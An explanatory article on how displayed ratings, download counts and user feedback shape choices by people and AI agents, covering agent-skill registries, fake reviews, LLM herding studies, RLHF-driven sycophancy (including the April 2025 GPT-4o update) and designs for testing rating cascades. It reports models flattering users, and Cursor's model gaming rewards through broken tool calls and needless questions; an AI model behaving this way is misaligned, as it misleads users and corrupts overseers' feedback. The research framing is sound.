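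Old ratings may not apply to what a skill does now. The money-radar skill fetched its list of recommended products from an outside website, so its publisher could change the recommendations after people had installed the skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside content that could change their behaviour. A skill could collect good ratings while harmless, then turn malicious without anyone installing a new version.

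### Fake reviews and perceived risk

People seem harder to mislead when they think they have something to lose. In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) studied 40,570 apps that reached the top 1,500 in China's App Store between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple removed about 10% of the apps' 58 million reviews, and the researchers classified 86% of those removed as manipulated.

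When an app's manipulated five-star reviews doubled, its rank improved by 11.1%, or 82 places, within a week. Manipulated one-star reviews also improved its rank, by 9.2%. Gu and colleagues suggest that readers recognised the negative reviews as fake and ignored them, while the extra reviews made the app more visible. The gains turned into losses after about a month as Apple removed the reviews, but the full correction could take six months. The study was not randomised, and developers who buy reviews may also buy advertising, so the reviews may not have caused all of the early improvement.

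The effects were weaker for paid apps and for apps other than games. Gu and colleagues think people read reviews more critically when they are spending money or need an app for something practical. The effects were also weaker for larger developers, which fits this explanation less well, since a well-known company should seem less risky. Users may already know enough about such a company to pay less attention to reviews. (One of the highlights in the researchers' summary names "unknown developers" instead, but the main text and its advice to developers both contradict this.)

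Nobody has run the same analysis on agent skills. Like the apps whose ranks moved most, skills are usually free and often come from little-known developers. A skill may be far riskier than a free game, but on Gu and colleagues' account, people's caution depends on the risk they perceive. Someone who thinks of a skill as a page of instructions may perceive little risk, especially if they can't tell from the listing that it can run commands.

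### AI agents that choose by popularity

Agents can search a registry and choose skills themselves. When Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, the agent chose Silverfort's test skill and explained that the skill had the highest score. ClawHub calculated that score from both the skill's text and its download count. The agent saw only the combined score, so it could not have discounted the downloads.

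This was a single demonstration. A much larger experiment, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), repeated the design of the parallel music markets with 13 language models. The researchers generated 48 new songs, so that none could have been in the models' training data, and showed the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented age, sex, country and musical taste. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of those songs to recommend.

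For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how often earlier agents in their own group had recommended each song. Half of these groups saw the titles in random order, and the other half saw the most recommended songs first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each group's recommendations differed from those of the agents who saw no counts. Seeing the counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. With the list in random order, the average divergence was about nine times that of the human listeners in the original experiment, and with the list sorted by count, it was about four times theirs.

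Eight of the models answered directly, and the other five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The direct models diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models on randomly ordered lists and 3.2 times as far on sorted lists. GPT-5 came close to the human figure on sorted lists, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

Reasoning may not be the cause, because the reasoning models were also generally more capable. Models with higher scores on a broad test of ability tended to diverge less, and GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, diverged more on sorted lists than some models that answered directly. With only 13 models, the two explanations are hard to separate. Either way, newer models may herd less on simple tasks like this one, as Hashemi and colleagues expect.

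Early choices also had lasting effects. For every model, the first 30 agents' recommendations on sorted lists predicted later agents' recommendations better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did. Later choices moved closer to independent taste in 15 of 16 groups of human listeners, but the models' choices did not move consistently, and their average change on sorted lists was close to zero. The correction van de Rijt found in human groups was therefore much less reliable among the models, although longer runs might still have produced it.

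The researchers make clear that the comparison with people is only qualitative. People listened to as many songs as they liked and downloaded the ones they wanted, while agents read lyrics and had to recommend exactly four songs. In the unsorted condition, people also saw the songs in a grid, while agents saw a list. Lyrics may give an agent less to judge by than hearing a song gives a person, and anyone with weaker evidence has more reason to follow others. The "nine times" figure could partly reflect this. A fair comparison would need people to do the agents' task with the same lyrics.

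Comparisons between the models don't have this problem, because every model did the same task. The researchers also found that divergence fell when agents could read 12 songs instead of four. An agent choosing a skill might likewise depend less on popularity if it read more of the candidates, but nobody has tested this.

### How models weigh other opinions against their own

Models follow others more readily when they are unsure. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions, then showed them an answer from another agent and recorded how often they switched. The researchers chose the other agent's answer using the model's own probabilities. The model switched 48% of the time when that answer was its second choice and 29% of the time when it was the one it had rated least likely.

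When shown their second choice, models switched on 51% of questions in a hard general-knowledge test but only 9% in an easier science test. Switching reduced their accuracy on factual questions. An agent choosing between two skills it has never used is probably closer to the hard test, since it has little evidence of its own.

Cho and colleagues also varied how they presented the opinions of larger groups. When models saw only how many agents supported each answer, they mostly followed the majority. When they saw individual agents' answers, they resisted the majority more if at least three agents agreed with them. They switched most often when the other agents gave reasons. A download count is most like the count of agents supporting each answer, but it leaves out people who looked at a skill and decided against it.

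Hu and Zhao (2026) tested the effect of a single opinion within a long document. For *Fin-Bias*, they collected 8,868 analysts' reports on companies, each opening with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. They asked models to give their own rating after reading the full report, the report without its opening sentence, or the report with a false rating in that sentence.

GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when it could not see the rating and 94.6% when it could. Seeing the rating therefore cut its disagreements by more than half, from 12.6% of cases to 5.4%. The increase in agreement was small because the rest of the report contained arguments for the analyst's view, so agreement was already high without the rating. Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement rose from 79.5% to 90.6%, which also cut its disagreements by more than half.

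A model could sensibly follow a real rating if the analyst knows more than the report contains. The false ratings are a better test because the rest of the report contradicted them. Hu and Zhao report that adding a rating, real or false, raised agreement with it by 5 to 10 percentage points depending on the model, and that larger models were not reliably immune. With the real ratings visible, the models predicted later stock performance correctly about 33% of the time, much like the analysts. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time, so neither the models nor the analysts showed much skill at prediction.

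### Whether a number in a prompt is social influence

A general objection to experiments like these is that the agents may not really interact. Real interaction is one of the six PIMMUR principles, which researchers proposed in 2025 as requirements for simulating societies with language models. Telling an agent in its prompt that other agents prefer an answer does not count as interaction, so the false analyst ratings and the scripted peers in Cho and colleagues' study fail this requirement. In the music experiment, the counts came from earlier agents' actual choices, but the agents never exchanged messages.

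This objection is weak for a skill registry. An agent searching ClawHub receives a skill's name, summary and score as text, much like an agent in an experiment, and has no contact with the people who downloaded the skill. Writing a number into a prompt is therefore a reasonable way to test whether displaying that number changes the agent's choice.

The music experiment has more trouble with two other PIMMUR requirements, that the prompt should not push agents towards a particular result and that agents should not be able to guess what the experiment is about. Agents first chose from only titles and counts, and those with sorted lists also learned that the order followed the counts. Popularity appears in every reasoning log from one model, DeepSeek-R1. This confirms that the counts entered its reasoning, but the prompt contained little other information. An agent on a real registry has a task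 to complete and can open a skill's files before installing it, so it may rely on the count less.

The objection is also stronger for claims about what happens over time. Hu and Zhao, like Cho and colleagues, measured how a model changes one answer. Their results don't show whether mistakes build up when each agent's install raises the count that the next agent sees. The music experiment included this feedback, but each group consisted of a single model, whereas ClawHub's downloads come from people and from agents running on many models. A more convincing test would give a mixed group of agents real tasks and a copy of a registry with randomly assigned starting counts, then record which skills they opened and which they installed.

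## Private feedback that reaches other users through training

Install counts and leaderboards influence the people who see them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat assistant are visible only to the company, but they can still change the responses later users get, because the company may train the next version of the model on them.

Suppose a tenant's lease requires three months' notice, and she asks an assistant to confirm that she can leave with one. It agrees, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. Her rating can reach other tenants in five steps:

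1. The company collects her rating with many others.
2. It trains a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers users will like.
3. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The company releases the new version, which agrees with mistaken tenants a little more often.
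5. Users rate the new version, and their ratings go into the next round of training.

Users in this loop don't defer to one another, so hiding their ratings from each other would not stop the loop. Honest ratings push the assistant towards whatever most people like, as they do on leaderboards, but here the company feeds the ratings straight into training.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

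Suppose that an assistant agrees with mistaken users in 20% of its answers, and that 52% of users prefer agreement when the answers are otherwise equal. A reward model that learns this preference will score the agreeable answer slightly higher every time. If the assistant writes four answers to each prompt and learns from the highest-scoring one, it will learn from an agreeable answer whenever at least one of the four agrees, which is 59% of the time. If it then agrees in 59% of its answers, another round will raise that to 97%. Real training is slower, because developers penalise large departures from the original model and reward other qualities too.

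In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a general condition under which training increases sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To a first approximation, training does this if answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than those that don't. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase.

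Meta has tried a similar method on live users of its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart emoji, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and collected at least a million prompts for each.

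| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart to end a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. When hearts were given the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every turn to users who had not finished. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts, and the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals.

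Only about one answer in 1,000 got a heart to begin with, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. But everyone assigned to that version got its more cheerful tone and about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Because of this selection effect, someone who asks about a lease and never rates anything would still get an assistant shaped partly by people who wanted company.

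### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but called this an early assessment. It gave no results for the same update without the ratings signal, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

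It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI's shorter statement from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described them as one of the signals the company already used to teach its models. The update may have given them a new role or more weight. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

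Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this version, known internally as HH, stood out from several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

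None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI maintains that none of its hands-on testers explicitly flagged sycophancy. But employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that staff had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

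OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call". Users complained publicly almost immediately. By Sunday the company had decided the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

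That late-March version was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. So the problem probably started before HH, and the thumbs signal added in April cannot have caused all of it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, try some models with volunteers before release, and publish the known limitations of each update.

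### Whether the launch decision was a cascade

In OpenAI's decision, a favourable total from many users outweighed the contrary evidence of a few people who had examined the product closely. This resembles a cascade, but the users in the A/B test had each tried the model rather than copying one another, so their approval was real evidence of what people liked. The expert testers also reported their doubts rather than deferring, and the company overruled them.

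OpenAI mistakenly treated users' approval as evidence that the model was not sycophantic. As an invented example, suppose one update in ten is too sycophantic, and that 90% of sycophantic updates pass an A/B test, compared with 80% of good ones. Passing the test then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 11%. If experts feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of good ones, their unease raises it further, to 43%. A few expert opinions could therefore deserve more weight than any number of satisfied users, because a bigger A/B test would only measure users' approval more precisely.

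The test also relied partly on the same kind of data as the training. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it compares in A/B tests, so the reward could teach the model to flatter users, and that flattery could then help it pass the test.

OpenAI already had independent ratings, but it measured only approval. Its error was also much easier to reverse than a cascade usually is. Everyone who used the new version could see how it behaved, and the company began withdrawing it within four days.

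### Whether users prefer agreeable answers

This kind of training would remove flattery if users rated it poorly. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people rate it using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two sycophantic versions were told to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly, and a baseline had no special instructions.

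In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Without pressure, all four did about equally well on general-knowledge questions.

Separately, 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. They rated the objective version lowest. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Its satisfaction score was 3.76, against 4.41 for the baseline, and its trust score was 3.73 against 4.26.

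These results do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answer and the accuracy figures come from a different task. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed with them. In a further study, 198 people revised emails with advice from one version of the model, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

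The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline, which was already quite agreeable. Perhaps users punish disagreement more than they reward extra flattery, in which case training on their ratings would do little to make an agreeable model more agreeable. But with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a point. A company with millions of ratings could detect a difference that small, and its reward model could learn from it.

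Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. With thumbs ratings, the same person always does both. A different rater would have no stake in whether the tenant was right about her notice period. This explanation is a conjecture, and the newsletter calls the question understudied.

Warning users is another possible remedy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no label, some were told only that the chatbot was AI, and others were warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some warnings also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

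The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The explicit warnings reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. Only the longer warning reduced people's ratings of the answers' quality, by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right or whether they meant to repair the relationship. The results do not rule out a small benefit, since the shorter warning could have reduced people's sense of being right by as much as 0.19 standard deviations.

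Everyone in this experiment used the sycophantic chatbot, so it cannot show whether they would have rated an accurate one lower. But the results suggest that a warning would change ratings only slightly, and that users who know a chatbot flatters people may still believe what it told them.

Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Users gave all three kinds a higher share of thumbs-up than they gave the average conversation.

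The share was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average where they had acted against their own values, often because they had come back to say they regretted it. Ratings may therefore penalise harmful answers when users recognise the harm, but reward them when users don't. This is a correlation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

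### What developers do with feedback now

OpenAI's first statement on GPT-4o promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI did not describe the change, and it still tracked whether people returned each day, week or month. Return visits are a doubtful safeguard, because HH did well on those too.

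Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company's newer, safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that what a company does with raw ratings matters. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited the harmful kinds of answer and generated 32 answers to each. They selected the answers that scored highest with a preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way hardly changed the share that were harmful. The preference model did not favour harmful answers the way users appeared to, but it did not reliably filter them out either.

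Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on rewards derived from users' interactions with it and can produce a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's results, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether someone keeps a piece of code is probably a better sign of quality than a thumbs-up, but the model still learned to exploit the rewards. It made broken tool calls, which avoided negative rewards, and put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions.

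### Evidence across several versions

No published study follows a thumbs-based reward through several rounds of training and release. Han and colleagues come close to measuring one part of that loop. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that they had not trained to earn heart reactions, their reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. A company can therefore predict quite accurately which version people will like, but the correlation does not show whether a preference grows from one version to the next.

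Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common among the Claude conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They do not attribute the rise to any model. The increase took months, and the people giving feedback may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer ordinary failures to report, so other problems make up a larger share of the data.

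Counting how often each version changes its answers to agree with users could also mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 models at different stages of training and finds that the later stages change how firmly a model holds its answer far more than how strongly a user's opinion affects that answer. A new version might therefore change its answers more often because it holds them less firmly, even if users' opinions affect it no more strongly than before.

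OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the best record of a reward's effects over several model versions. It traces a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI later found that a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

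The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never offered it, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its training examples contained many of the same words. OpenAI designed this reward itself rather than deriving it from users' thumbs ratings. But if flattery spreads in the same way, removing a thumbs signal will not be enough to stop it while the next model is still learning from the answers of models trained on that signal.

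## Testing a live platform for a cascade

Products with high early ratings usually get high later ones too, but this is not evidence that early ratings influence later ones, because a good product pleases early and late users alike. To test for influence, an operator has to change what raters see while keeping the product and its users the same. Three designs can do this. None of the studies they come from had people rate AI products, although Hashemi and colleagues ran one of the designs on AI agents.

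### Why early and late ratings agree anyway

Suppose half the chatbots in a store please 90% of their users, the other half please 60%, and nobody sees anyone else's rating. The share of positive votes among a chatbot's first ten ratings will still correlate at about 0.73 with the share among its next hundred.

Early and late ratings can also agree because the users are similar. If lawyers discover the contract chatbot and recommend it to other lawyers, early and late raters will agree because they want the same things from it. Data on how a group behaves generally cannot show whether the group's average influences its members, which Manski (1993) called the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer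 who knew nothing about optics or people could not tell which was moving the other, however long they watched. Likewise, an operator cannot solve the problem by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

A weak correlation would not rule out influence either. Kontalexi and colleagues showed that if unhappy users defer more than happy ones, an average can settle permanently too high, whatever the early ratings were.

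### Hiding the score from some raters

In the simplest design, the operator hides the average from randomly chosen raters and compares their ratings with everyone else's. In the lease example, the fourth user's rating form would show either the 5.0 average or no score. The operator should assign the user to one of these groups when the user opens the form, because hiding the score earlier, on the listing, could change who tries the chatbot and so produce a gap in ratings even if seeing the average doesn't influence raters.

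A user may still remember the score from the listing even if it is hidden when she rates the chatbot. The operator can therefore run the same comparison among users who never saw a score on the listing. Showing or hiding the score independently at each stage gives four versions, which also let the operator measure how much the score affects which chatbot people choose.

Comparing only the overall averages could miss a lot of influence. If raters give the displayed average a weight of w and their own view the rest, the gap between the arms is w times the displayed average minus the blind average. A chatbot with a displayed average of 4.0 and a blind average of 4.0 will show no gap, however much people copy. Across a store, overrated and underrated products can cancel out. The operator should analyse these two groups separately, using half of the blind ratings to sort the products and the other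 half to measure the gap. Copying also makes ratings more alike. If w is 0.5, the standard deviation of a product's ratings will be half as large when people see the average.

To look for a cascade, the operator also needs evidence about each session, such as an automated check for notice periods that aren't in the lease. If w is 0.5, seeing the average halves the difference in ratings between users who encountered an error and those who didn't, while in a cascade the difference would disappear.

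Blind ratings should stay out of the public average during the test. Otherwise they will correct the score that other raters see and shrink the gap the operator is trying to measure.

### Running separate groups

To test whether early luck affects products' final rankings, an operator can copy the parallel music markets by randomly assigning users to groups and showing each group only its own ratings. If a chatbot finishes first in one group and tenth in another, its quality cannot explain the difference.

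Chance can explain some of it, though. If a chatbot pleases 80% of users, two groups of 100 raters who see no scores will still differ by about 4.5 percentage points on average. The test therefore needs a comparison group that sees no ratings. Hashemi and colleagues split theirs into random halves 1,000 times, each half the same size as one of the other groups, and averaged the differences. They then calculated

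U = average of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)|

over every song i and every pair of groups j and k that saw counts, where p_j(i) is the song's share of recommendations in group j. Eight groups give 28 pairs. If U is clearly larger than the difference between the random halves, feedback has made the results less predictable. For ratings, p could be the share of positive votes.

An operator can use the same groups to check whether early mistakes fade. In Hashemi and colleagues' analysis of the original music experiments, the rank correlation between songs' downloads and their appeal to independent listeners rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second when songs appeared in random order. It rose from 0.58 to 0.66 when the most downloaded songs came first. The same chatbot will have different displayed averages in different groups, so an operator can also plot the average new rating against the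 displayed average. If the curve crosses the diagonal only once, the effect of early luck should eventually fade.

This design measures the combined effect of ratings, rankings and choices. The operator can separate their effects by giving some groups a randomly ordered list. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (2014) included a control condition in which each user saw stories in a new random order without vote counts.

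The test must also keep the groups from influencing one another through a shared ranking algorithm. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a live test that promoted recent content in some countries. Engagement with that content was also higher in untreated countries whose users had similar viewing or reading histories to users in the treated countries. Training a separate algorithm for each group prevents this influence, but each algorithm then has less data and may make worse recommendations. Putting people who use the same products in the same group reduces the influence without discarding data. Colleagues who share a workspace should be in one group even if the algorithm is not shared, because they talk to one another.

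Separate groups suit only popular products. A chatbot that collects 80 ratings during the test would have just ten in each of eight groups.

### Using a past interface change

If a platform once showed the average rating beside the rating form and later removed it, the operator can check whether the same people's ratings of the same products became less correlated with the average after the change. Product quality and shared tastes should contribute to the correlation in both periods, so a sudden drop suggests that seeing the average had influenced ratings. *Social Influence in Online Reviews* (Di Lizia, 2024) applied this method to a change on the game store Steam and attributed about 30% of the correlation to seeing the average.

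Comparing ratings before and after a design change can mislead if something else changed at the same time. A simpler rating form may attract people with weaker opinions, or the AI company may release a new model in the same week. If the operator changed the website months before the phone app, ratings from app users during those months can show what would have happened without the change.

An auditor with no control over the platform could compare a product's ratings on two sites. Lederrey found beers that had received a very high first rating on one site and a very low one on another. After at least 20 ratings, their averages were still 0.28 standard deviations higher on the site where they had started well. An auditor could make the same comparison for agent skills on two registries, provided both list the same version and their users have similar tastes. The method needs a large catalogue,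 because only 254 of the 12,890 beers with at least five ratings on each site had such opposite starts.

If none of this is possible, statistical adjustment is a weaker substitute. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, model the log odds of a positive vote on an answer as

quality + λ × (share of earlier votes that were positive) + ν × (relative length) + β / (1 + rank)

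and estimate each answer's quality from its voting history. The method assumes that, apart from length, nothing unmeasured affects both an answer's earlier votes or position and its next vote. An unannounced model update would break that assumption, because the model could mistake a real change in quality for herding. The estimates are more useful for deciding which products to test than for replacing a test.

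### Why planting false votes is a poor choice

Muchnik and colleagues found clear evidence of influence by casting false votes, but they did so on news site comments, where less was at stake. A false five-star rating on an agent skill could persuade someone to give a malicious program access to their passwords, and a false one-star rating could drive people from a safe skill to a dangerous one. The harm would also continue after the test if later raters copied the score.

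Researchers have been careful even with milder interventions. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave real awards to Reddit users and studied how they behaved afterwards. They excluded communities about politics, mental health and self-help, then screened individual posts for sensitive topics, a screen that a medical chatbot would not have passed.

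Hiding a score gives no one false information, but it can remove a warning. Where safety is at stake, the operator should hide scores only on the rating form and keep incident reports and security warnings visible to everyone.

### How many raters the test needs

Suppose 80% of blind ratings are positive and the operator wants to detect a rise to 83% when people see the score. Under the simple model above, a displayed score of 95% positive would cause this rise if w were 0.2. The usual formula for the number of raters in each arm is

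n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.83. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 2,600 raters per arm. An operator who wants to hide the score from only one rater in ten would need about 1,500 blind raters and 13,800 others.

Sometimes the operator must randomise whole products, for example to avoid showing a score to one colleague and hiding it from another. Ratings of the same product resemble one another, so each adds less information. The operator then multiplies the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of raters per product. The ICC, or intra-group correlation, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between products. *Methods for sample size determination in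 cluster randomized trials* confirms that this formula works for yes-or-no outcomes if every group is the same size.

With 30 raters per product and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45, which gives about 6,400 raters per arm. The table shows how other assumptions change this.

| What the operator randomises | ICC | Multiplier | Raters per arm | Products per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
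| Individual raters | Not needed | 1 | 2,600 | Any number |
| Products with 10 raters each | 0.05 | 1.45 | 3,800 | 381 |
| Products with 30 raters each | 0.05 | 2.45 | 6,400 | 215 |
| Products with 30 raters on average, but very uneven numbers | 0.05 | 3.95 | 10,400 | 346 |
| Products with 30 raters each | 0.20 | 6.8 | 17,900 | 596 |

The row for uneven numbers assumes that the standard deviation of the number of raters per product equals the average. It uses a correction by Eldridge and colleagues, described in *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss*. Real app stores may be even more uneven.

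The ICC of 0.05 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs between 0 and 0.20, but that range does not come from AI products. If 80% of ratings are positive, an ICC of 0.05 means that products' true scores have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. An operator can estimate the actual ICC from past ratings before choosing a sample size.

A test for a cascade can be much smaller if it focuses on users who encountered an error. Suppose 60% of them rate the chatbot negatively when they see no average rating, but only 40% do when they see a high one. Detecting this difference takes about 95 such users per arm, which means 950 raters per arm if one session in ten contains an error. The operator could also recruit people and show them all the same faulty lease summary. *GuessTheKarma* (2018) points out that assigning items instead of letting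 people choose them reduces selection effects.

### Checking ratings against measured errors

Blind ratings can agree and still be wrong. Users of the money-radar skill could each have rated it highly without knowing about its hidden commissions. The operator therefore needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on ratings, such as how often each chatbot invents a clause when summarising 200 leases with known terms. For agent skills, the measure could be the number of confirmed incidents per thousand installs.

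If blind averages predict these error rates better than visible averages do, showing scores is making the ratings less informative. If neither predicts them, hiding scores will not make the ratings a useful guide to safety.

*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, a study of Airbnb, reports that reviews written in return for an incentive were more negative than others and concludes that they were less closely related to quality. Because the negative reviews could look more honest, the researchers learned not to judge a rating system by its ratings alone.

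Researchers can also use an outside measure to test whether uninformative votes lead to bad choices. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the reasons voters gave in Wikipedia's administrator elections. Later voters cited less evidence and more often wrote comments such as "per above". Yet administrators whose supporters gave thin reasons were no less active afterwards and no more likely to lose the job for misconduct. People had examined the candidates less closely than the votes implied, but the researchers found no sign that Wikipedia had chosen worse administrators.

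### What different results mean

In the table, "anchoring" means the kind of social influence bias in which a user's rating moves towards the displayed average but still reflects their own experience.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Users who met an error give low ratings on a blank form, but the same ratings as everyone else when they see a high average | Cascade | Politeness or laziness |
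| Ratings move towards the displayed average, but users who met an error still give lower ones | Anchoring | Some users copy the score completely and others ignore it |
| A higher position brings a product more views, but the same share of viewers choose it and their ratings don't change | Exposure | A change in the mix of viewers that hides other effects |
| With scores hidden from everyone, a random sample of users gives lower ratings than people who volunteer them | Selection | Unhappy users are more likely to answer the survey |
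| Final scores differ more between separate groups than between groups that see no ratings | Path dependence | Copying, exposure or both may have produced it |
| After a faulty update, new blind ratings fall but new visible ones do not | Harmful cascade | Very strong anchoring |

The distribution of ratings can help distinguish anchoring from a mixture of copiers and independent raters. If users who encountered an error would give two stars without seeing earlier ratings, showing them a 5.0 average should produce many threes and fours under anchoring, but mostly twos and fives under a mixture.

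Short, deferential reviews are not enough to show a cascade. If the Wikipedia voters had been following the vote count, their reasons should have thinned fastest in one-sided elections, but Chen and colleagues found that they thinned faster in close ones. The trend disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much earlier voters had written, which suggests that later voters had little left to add. The researchers could not rule out that later voters were deferring to the earlier arguments without checking them.

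Changing two things at once makes the results much harder to interpret. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) found that buyers who reviewed a product after an email request gave up to half a star more than people who reviewed it unprompted. The emails showed no existing ratings, but they also reached different people, so the gap could reflect the influence of earlier ratings, differences in who wrote reviews, or both. Showing the ratings in a random half of the emails would have separated the two effects.

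### What a null result can rule out

If a test with 2,600 raters per arm finds no difference at all, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.2 to +2.2 percentage points. The operator can then rule out a larger average effect on those products during that period. Seeing the score might still affect which products people choose, or how they rate new products that have only three ratings.

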